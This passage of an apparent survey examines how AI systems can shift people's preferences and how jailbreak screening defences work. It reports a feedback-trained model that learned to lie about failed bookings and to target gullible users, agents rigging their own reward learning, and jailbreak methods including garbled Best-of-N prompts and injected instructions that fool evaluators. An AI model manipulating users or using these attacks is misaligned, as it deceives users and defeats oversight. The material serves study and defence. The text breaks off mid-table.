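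Taken strictly, Sunstein's test excludes too much. A song can grow on us with little reflection because the radio keeps playing it. Under the broad definition of preference, many preferences are automatic from the start. Preference-change preferences account for such cases better, because people can know that repetition affects them and still not mind hearing the radio.

However, a sufficiently powerful influence could also change Maya's meta-preferences, so that she approves of something she would earlier have refused. Her approval therefore counts for little unless she gives it before the change. But if the change is as deep as becoming a parent, she may not know what she is approving.

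Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test for whether an AI *overrides* a person's reward function R. It does so if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that they get much less reward by R than they could have. An informative advert helps Maya get what she wants, but a manipulative one might lead her to buy cake when R favours salad, giving her a regret of 2.

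The test needs R, which behaviour alone can't provide. It also has no natural starting point, so an AI that merely failed to make Maya perfectly rational would count as overriding her. Even the app with the edited photos would pass the test if R favoured salad. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. A test of outcomes has to be combined with a test of the process, which preference-change preferences are meant to provide.

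### How far AI moves opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a kind of hidden influence that most people would probably reject. They built a chatbot with features similar to those of commercial ones and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

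| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question attitude scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for or opposition to $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among people the chatbot did try to persuade, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. People also noticed something, since they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

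This is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions. A company that trained a model to persuade might achieve more, but would run a greater risk of being caught. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they tested for an effect.

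The measured effect of persuasion depends heavily on when it is measured. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders on British policy questions. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 12.9. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The 21-point change in the American experiment may fade in the same way.

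The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

### From opinions to preferences

Someone's opinion about basic income depends partly on what they think the policy would do and partly on how much they value the results. If a chatbot convinces Maya that basic income reduces poverty, she may come to support it without caring more about poverty. Factual claims were important in the British experiments, which fits this explanation, although Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why claims persuade.

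By the broad definition, Maya's new attitude is a preference. A system that serves her still needs to identify the beliefs behind it, because they could be false. If the chatbot's claims were wrong, Maya needs a correction, and a system that simply acted on her new opinion would serve her badly.

Behaviour is somewhat closer to preference. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, so there is no evidence that either created a lasting preference for giving.

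In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first.

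The researchers also ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study is much better evidence of preference change than a shift in political opinion, and it supports the framework's claim that behaviour shapes preference.

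The change may not have been fundamental. Before their conversations, people in the experiments expected an AI to be less judgemental than a human but also less supportive. Some may have found it more supportive than they expected, which would make their new preference derived, like the student's after learning the real chance of admission. Others may have got used to confiding in a machine. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give people accurate information about AI support before the month begins and see whether their preferences still shift. They could also ask people, before the first conversation, whether they would want such a shift.

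## Serving people whose preferences change

If a month of conversations with an AI leads Maya to prefer confiding in machines, she will probably rate the AI highly at the end. At the start, she might have objected to the whole process. A developer who trains the AI on her ratings has to decide whether to use her earlier or later judgment. The decision matters because an AI that can change Maya's preferences can earn high ratings either by serving the preferences she already has or by giving her ones that are easier to serve.

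### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child torn between banking and medicine can ask either parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Bankers earn reward more easily, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

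Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward will ask the mother. The child isn't really learning, because it chose its reward function when it chose whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process *riggable*.

Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the reward, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is worse by both reward functions, since the banker's reward falls from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0. The agent accepts a certain loss under either reward function in order to adopt the one that gives the higher reward.

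Formally, a learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), where h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R,

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. The agent's actions can then reveal information about the reward function, but they can't push the average in a direction the agent would profit from.

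A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that facts about the environment μ determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

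Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns reward for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that the reward favours white is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and loses on purpose.

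Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. This offers limited reassurance, because equal expectations imply the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would throw the game under either process.

Their proposed remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a note in the next hour has an incentive to write the note itself. Telling it to maximise the reward function the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on removes that incentive, because the agent's own note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

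They tested this on a small grid where an agent could walk to some money, a stethoscope or either parent, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. The correct career was whatever the mother would say. The counterfactual agent followed this rule, while the ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first.

| What the agents know | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
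|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

In the second case, the ordinary agent already knew the answer but avoided asking. Until it asked, its reward function weighted the two careers equally, and so assigned a reward of 4.9 for taking the money.

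Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify at run time to be riggable, so the remedy would require designers to settle a great deal in advance. If the standard is what Maya would have wanted without her assistant, it also ignores anything worthwhile that she came to value through using the assistant.

### Two evenings of videos

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose judgements change, unlike the parents' answers in the career example. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, replaces the usual single reward function with a set of possible states of mind θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. A transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a will lead to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′. Carroll and colleagues call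 the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In an invented example, a video app will show Maya the same kind of video on two evenings. She starts out liking cookery, but one evening of gossip would make her a gossip fan, and one evening of conspiracy theories would make her a believer. The middle columns show how much she values an evening of each kind before and after her preferences change.

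| Videos | Value before | Value after | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 6 | 6 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Gossip | 4 | 10 | 8 | **14** | 20 |
| Conspiracy theories | −20 | 15 | −40 | −5 | **30** |

If the app goes by her initial preferences, it shows cookery. If it goes by her current preferences, it scores each evening by what she likes that evening, so gossip wins with 4 + 10 = 14. If it goes by her final preferences, it scores even the first evening by what she likes after becoming a believer, so conspiracy theories win.

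The app's choice also depends on its *horizon*, the length of time over which it plans. An app that goes by current preferences shows cookery if it plans for one evening, gossip if it plans for two to five, and conspiracy theories if it plans for six or more. At six evenings, conspiracy theories score 55 points against 54 for gossip, because the later evenings make up for the awful first one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people with two possible states of mind. If the influenced state allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that goes by current preferences will bring it about once its horizon is long enough.

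A short horizon is not always safer, though. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Rewards and probabilities alone can't always determine which influence on a person's preferences is legitimate. Suppose we replace gossip with opera in Maya's example and leave the numbers unchanged. Maya would be mildly interested in opera at first and love it after one evening, but an app that went by her initial preferences would never show it to her. Going by those preferences is then less obviously right than it may have seemed with gossip. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They note that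 a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

### Eight standards, none of them safe

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Does it reward unwanted influence? | Does it block welcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | Often | No |
| Final preferences | Yes, almost without limit | No |
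| Initial preferences | Sometimes | Yes, it can lock in old preferences |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Sometimes | Yes, if the change depends on the AI |
| Current preferences, but the AI must not alter how they develop | No | Yes, and often allows only inaction |
| Immediate reward only | Sometimes, as with clickbait | It can't plan for slow change |
| One privileged set of preferences | Sometimes | Depends on the set chosen |
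| At least as good as inaction by every possible set of preferences | Only if every set accepts the result | Yes, if any set rejects the result |

Maximising total clicks in a recommender system is close to the first objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the second, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users. Both comparisons are rough, since no developer writes down a θ.

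A fixed standard can still lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and finds that he hates it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will keep encouraging him, even though each step is worth −10 under the preferences he now has. The same problem affects value extrapolation, because an extrapolated goal would be a privileged set of preferences. Even if the extrapolation were correct, pursuing the goal could make someone reject it.

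The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It guarantees that no version of the person is worse off than they would be without the system, but in Bob's case the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but they remain cautiously hopeful because people manage, without a theory of how to do so, to help friends who change their minds.

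### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the users who rated it. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations started from 128,000 prompts in 28 kinds of situation.

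Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In simulated therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, the model left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

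Every user in these tests rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the team reduced the share of such users. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint.

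A developer could easily miss this, because after training in which 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

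Not all of these results involve preference change. In the therapy sessions, the model mostly approved of wishes that users already had, and only the advice task clearly changed what users chose. That task also assumed that people who tried the harmful thing would enjoy it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The targeting result is the most worrying, because it can occur when only a few people reward bad advice. It also shows that a short horizon offers little protection, since these conversations lasted one or two steps.

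Something similar soon happened with real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of its main one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But by the reasoning of the video example, it could also reward changing people so that they stay satisfied.

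Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got more thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

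Most of these users actively asked the AI for verdicts and scripts, so their ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to it, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a high rating at the end of a conversation is poor evidence that the conversation served the person well.

### How much of this comes from feedback?

Two later studies make it harder to blame human ratings alone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

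The collections behind this average gave very different results. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website and −2.3 points in one designed to represent diverse values. The results therefore depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

Personal information had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This happened without further training, so cleaning up the training feedback would not be enough to prevent it.

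In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 families of open models through 741 stages of training. In most families, models gave way to users' opinions before developers trained them to be assistants. That training largely determined which questions they gave way on. Feedback thus seems to redirect a tendency that models pick up from text, which could help explain why the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments emerged so quickly.

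### Limits on influence

If no objective is safe by itself, designers could restrict how a system pursues it, for example by using people's preferences about how their preferences change. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other respondents may simply not have raised the issue, so a developer would have to ask each user directly.

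Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes explicitly, but they suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one set of preferences to another. Suppose Maya assigns a penalty of 5 to having an app change her tastes. Over two evenings, gossip scores 14 − 5 = 9 by her current preferences and cookery scores 12, so the app chooses cookery. Over three evenings, gossip scores 19 after the penalty and cookery scores 18, so the app changes her tastes anyway. Such a penalty can always be outweighed if the app has enough time. If Maya means to refuse the change altogether, the designers have to make her objection a constraint.

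Kanwal and Tran do use constraints. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, but may only use policies that meet five conditions. One is a limit on influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under a baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The limit requires

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

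B is a total budget and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, but both formulas measure distance from the baseline. Suppose Maya comes to love opera, which moves her 6 points from the baseline, and she stays that way. The sum grows by 6 every evening, so it exceeds a budget of 100 after 17 evenings even though she changed only once. δ_max caps how far she is from the baseline, so even a very slow change would eventually reach it. Measuring the change from one step to the next would fit the stated purpose better.

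Even a corrected limit would treat opera and gossip alike, because both change her preferences by the same amount. The other conditions therefore have to separate good changes from bad ones. One forbids the system from making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate, which rules out the conspiracy videos. Another requires the person to endorse the result afterwards. By itself, this has the same weakness as going by final preferences, because a convinced believer would endorse the conspiracy videos. The remaining two require the system to avoid setting someone's short-term wants against their deeper values, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

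Kanwal and Tran criticise Carroll and colleagues' last objective for often recommending inaction. They admit that their own baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and the person may need a large change. Their framework is more flexible than a single objective, but nobody can run it yet because they leave the thresholds and the measure of distance for others to choose.

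### Fixed values and moving ones

All these constraints could themselves become outdated. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, an essay first posted in December 2025, argues that no fixed statement of values is enough for an AI that acts autonomously. The argument combines three older philosophical problems:

- Data about what people choose can't establish what an AI ought to value.
- Values such as liberty and safety may have no common measure, so no single scoring function can represent them all.
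- An AI changes the world it acts in, so any fixed encoding of values will eventually fit that world badly.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For instance, designers could keep several objectives without ranking them, which fits the second point. But the third point implies that the meanings of those objectives will change. Suppose an assistant must get consent before acting, and its users grow so attached to it that they approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" could now mean either explicit approval or approval free of manipulation, which is a case of value splintering caused by the AI's own influence.

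Spizzirri argues that relying on meta-preferences doesn't avoid the trap, because people disagree about those too. Regular retraining doesn't avoid it either, because it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The trap occurs when a statement of values stops responding to the process it governs. Under an *open specification*, continuing interaction with people could revise both the system's objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective.

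The argument gives good reason to expect that fixed values will need revision, but the word "trap" is too strong. Spizzirri accepts that the argument doesn't prove every fixed approach must fail, and thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The third problem also seems less severe for a system that can notice when a concept has split and ask which meaning people want. The essay describes what an open specification should achieve, but doesn't provide a working mechanism.

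The opposite worry is that a system which keeps updating will follow preferences it has shaped itself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering". A system gradually moves users towards wishes that suit its own objectives, then appears to be serving those users. An open specification is exposed to this because a goal that people can revise at run time is almost certainly riggable. The attached users in the consent example would also approve the revisions.

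Spizzirri acknowledges that someone or something could manipulate the updating process, but considers this risk easier to manage because people can watch the process and intervene, as they do with a child's moral development. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a child seldom changes the values of everyone raising it, whereas a popular assistant might influence most of the people who are supposed to correct it.

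As a middle course, the system could keep updating its estimate of users' preferences but give less weight to evidence it could have shaped. A developer could give some users a simpler system and compare how the two groups' preferences change over a year. Changes that appear in both groups would be safer to follow. Changes that appear only among users of the full system would need a closer look, because the system might have drawn users towards gossip or introduced them to opera. The developer could check whether those users had agreed beforehand to that kind of influence and whether it had relied on false claims. The comparison would become harder as more people used such systems, because AI would also influence the control group indirectly, through the people they read, watched and talked to.

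## Screening prompts to stop jailbreaks

Some users write jailbreaks to get a chatbot to do things its developers trained it to refuse, such as helping with a burglary. These users deliberately look for prompts unlike those in the chatbot's training, whereas a CoinRun agent encounters a moved coin by accident.

### Why refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why refusal training fails. One is that a model's objectives compete. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the other two.

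The other is *mismatched generalisation*. A model acquires its skills from an enormous and varied collection of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand a request in a format or encoding that never appeared in its refusal training, and may answer as if the request were harmless. As in goal misgeneralisation, the model keeps its skills in the new situation but not the intended restraint.

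Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When they asked directly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude v1.3 answered none. They then tried 28 jailbreak methods, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-playing methods, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training didn't protect it from other kinds of jailbreak. Similarly, one labelled photograph of a fox on snow eliminates only some of the rules that fit the original photographs.

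A larger model can be more vulnerable to jailbreaks. GPT-4 answered about a third of requests written in one common encoding, while the same method rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it usually couldn't decode them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter may be unable to interpret a request that the model can. These models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence of the same mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards, using combinations of techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

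### An evaluator and a reminder

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users got past its safeguards on the first day. On 6 December, *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2022) proposed that a separate language model judge each prompt before ChatGPT received it. Gorman devised the method. Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT itself as the evaluator and had it play Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they chose for his strong "security mindset". They told it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts, and asked it to answer yes or no and then explain its answer.

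In a few informal tests, the evaluator rejected harmful requests disguised as poems and stories, and accepted a question about the time in another city. Armstrong and Gorman gave a 95% chance that someone would break this version within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would still be useful for AI short of superintelligence.

Readers broke the evaluator, as the comments on *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* show. It received its instructions and the suspect prompt as one piece of text, so a prompt that imitated instructions could lead it to answer yes. Armstrong suggested marking off the prompt with random characters as a temporary fix, and eventually retraining the model to distinguish the instructions from the prompt.

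The evaluator was also far too strict. One reader tried four harmless prompts, including a request for *Beowulf* in the form of a television theme song, and the evaluator rejected them all. Another pointed out that it gave its verdict before its reasoning, so the reasoning could only justify a decision already made. Another concern was that the extra step might double the price of each query.

Another defence, which takes less computation, is to remind the chatbot itself how to behave. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed a short instruction to act responsibly before and after each user's message. Inoculation prompting also adds an instruction, but during training. They tested this *self-reminder* on 580 prompts, made by pairing each of 58 jailbreaks with each of 10 harmful tasks.

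| Model | Jailbreaks that worked without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder helped Vicuna least, probably because its developers had put little emphasis on values in training. ChatGPT's results on ordinary language tasks barely changed, except that its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0% on a task where it could give a neutral answer. The reminder also worked fairly well against two jailbreaks that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions. It was much less effective against a multi-step method of extracting private email addresses, whose success rate fell only from 93% to 80% in one test.

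### How DATDP reaches a verdict

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues returned to the separate evaluator in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025). Their method, DATDP, asks the evaluator whether a prompt could be dangerous to answer or an attempt to trick the model. The evaluator must reason step by step before answering "yes" or "no", which corrects the 2022 order, where the answer came first.

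In DATDP, the evaluator answers this question five times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25 times if it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model whose answers vary more. Each "yes" scores +2 and each "no" scores −1. The user gets an error message if the total is positive, and the prompt goes to the chatbot if it is negative.

With k "yes" answers out of n, the total is

2k − (n − k) = 3k − n,

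so DATDP blocks a prompt when more than a third of the answers are "yes". This takes at least 2 of 5, or 9 of 25. DATDP discards any answer that doesn't end in "yes" or "no", which happened with Llama but not with Claude. If 24 valid answers remain and 8 are "yes", the total is exactly 0, and the published rule doesn't cover that case.

Suppose that each judgement independently flags a prompt with probability p. With five judgements, the prompt gets through only if it receives no "yes" or one, so the chance that DATDP blocks it is

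1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

| Chance that one judgement flags the prompt | Blocked after 5 judgements | Blocked after 25 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 0.0002% |
| 20% | 26% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 81% | 95% |

If the prompt in the bottom row is harmful and the one in the top row is harmless, repetition improves both results. But if the prompt in the middle row is harmful, 25 judgements are worse than one. Repetition makes the verdict more consistent, so if the evaluator usually misjudges a prompt, the final verdict will nearly always be wrong.

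The figures also assume independent judgements, but DATDP's all come from one model with one set of instructions. Suppose the evaluator always flags half of a collection of harmful prompts and never flags the other half. One judgement catches 50%, and five judgements still catch 50%, not 81%. Likewise, if the evaluator always flags the same 5% of harmless prompts, repeating the judgement doesn't clear any of them.

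### Six sets of prompts

Armstrong and colleagues tested DATDP against *Best-of-N jailbreaking*, an automated attack that John Hughes and colleagues described in 2024. The attack makes random changes to the way a harmful request is typed and keeps trying until one version works. With 10,000 versions per request, it had succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

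To replicate it, Armstrong and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and made 5,000 altered versions of each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 26,946 (3.4%) of these 795,000 prompts. They then ran DATDP on six sets of prompts. The table shows the percentage blocked, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompts | Number | Claude as evaluator | Llama as evaluator |
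|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, unaltered | 159 | 100% (97.71–100) | 98.74% (95.53–99.85) |
| Successful jailbreaks published by Hughes and colleagues | 1,045 | 100% (99.65–100) | 100% (99.65–100) |
| Altered prompts that had jailbroken Llama | 1,000 | 99.90% (99.44–100) | 99.80% (99.28–99.98) |
| Altered prompts that had failed to jailbreak Llama | 1,000 | 99.50% (98.84–99.84) | 100% (99.63–100) |
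| Altered prompts chosen regardless of success | 1,590 | 99.94% (99.65–100) | 99.94% (99.65–100) |
| Harmless prompts | 250 | 0% (0–1.46) | 0.40% (0.01–2.21) |

The results on harmful prompts are excellent, and the small evaluator did almost as well as the large one. The bottom row is less informative because it covers only 250 harmless prompts. Claude blocked none of them, but its true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 1.46%. To show by the same method that the rate was below 0.05%, the team would have needed to test about 7,400 harmless prompts without a false refusal.

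The misses suggest that errors are correlated. Each evaluator missed one of the 1,590 prompts in the fifth row, and it was the same one, a garbled version of a three-word request for racist abuse. If each had missed one prompt at random, the chance of both missing the same one would have been 1 in 1,590. Two of the five prompts that Claude missed in the fourth row were versions of the same request, and Claude answered "no" to one of them all five times.

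The other four had each received one "yes", so a stricter rule that blocked a prompt after a single "yes" would have caught them. But if each judgement has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, that rule would block the prompt 23% of the time, compared with 2.3% under the actual rule.

### How much harder for the attacker?

Armstrong and colleagues put DATDP's overall effectiveness at roughly 99.7% and expect it to make this kind of jailbreaking about 500 times harder. These figures are inconsistent, because if 0.3% of prompts get through, an attacker needs about 333 times as many attempts (1/0.003). A factor of 500 would require 99.8% effectiveness, which is the Llama evaluator's rate on the prompts that had jailbroken Llama. The evaluator missed two of 1,000 such prompts, and the confidence interval for that rate corresponds to a factor of anywhere from about 140 to several thousand.

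Both factors are based on the assumption that DATDP misses the same proportion of versions of every request. But the misses seem to cluster around a few requests, and if so, those requests will be much easier to get through than the average suggests.

The attack is also automated, so it can try thousands of versions of a request. About one altered prompt in 30 worked on Llama without DATDP. Reducing that rate by a factor of 333 would leave about one in 10,000, and Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 versions of each request. The defence would still be valuable, because a provider could suspend an account long before it had sent thousands of blocked prompts.

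Armstrong and colleagues also tried having the Llama evaluator judge the chatbot's responses instead of the prompts. This worked less well at first, blocking only 760 of the 1,000 responses from successful jailbreaks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have been more permissive than the program that had classed those responses as harmful. Some of the responses gave little harmful help. For example, when asked how to find garages that dismantle stolen cars, Llama had recommended contacting the Johannesburg Chamber of Commerce.

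Screening responses caught all three jailbreaks that one or the other prompt evaluator had missed. Screening both prompts and responses might therefore be better than screening either alone, though three cases are too few to measure the benefit.

### Clear to one model, obscure to another

Armstrong and colleagues attribute DATDP's success to a conflict between two things an attacker needs. The prompt must be clear enough for the chatbot to give a harmful answer, but not clear enough for the evaluator to detect the danger. Garbling a request makes it hard to achieve both, and also makes the prompt look like a jailbreak attempt. Screening the response and rewording the prompt before the chatbot receives it would each add another constraint.

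The results fit this explanation. As an evaluator, Llama blocked 99.8% of the prompts that had jailbroken it as a chatbot, so it could recognise the danger in requests it would otherwise have answered. It did slightly worse on the unaltered HarmBench requests, whose spelling would not have aroused suspicion, missing two that asked for slanted political articles.

The conflict is weaker if the chatbot is much more capable than the evaluator. Wei and colleagues object to weak filters because a small model may be unable to read something that a large one reads easily. Llama's good results don't weaken this objection, because the test prompts were garbled English that both evaluators could usually read.

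An attacker can also get past an evaluator that understands the prompt. The evaluator may mistake a harmful request for an innocent one, or follow instructions inside the text it is supposed to assess, as the 2022 version did. DATDP separates the user's text from the rest of the evaluator's input with only a pair of angle brackets.

None of the tests covered these possibilities, because the attack that produced the altered prompts targeted only the chatbot, not an evaluator. The blocking rates therefore measure how well DATDP performs against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. An attacker who could study it and adapt might do much better.

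### Defensive prompts that a program learns

People wrote the self-reminder by hand, but a program can also search for a defensive text, or for a string of numbers that has the same effect inside the model. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods, PAT, RPO and DRO, with a new one, DDPO. The older methods learn one addition and use it for every prompt. DDPO reads the model's internal activity partway through processing a prompt, and a small network uses this to produce an addition for that prompt. The model's own parameters don't change.

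They trained DDPO on 50 examples covering two kinds of jailbreak, then tested every method on nine kinds of harmful prompt, with 230 new prompts of each. They also used 500 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for help apologising to a professor after "bombing" a test. These are the results for the Vicuna model.

| Defence | Attacks that worked | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | Score on a general knowledge test |
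|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 90.9% | 54.7% |
| PAT | 21.3% | 79.0% | 40.6% |
| RPO | 3.0% | 11.8% | 26.0% |
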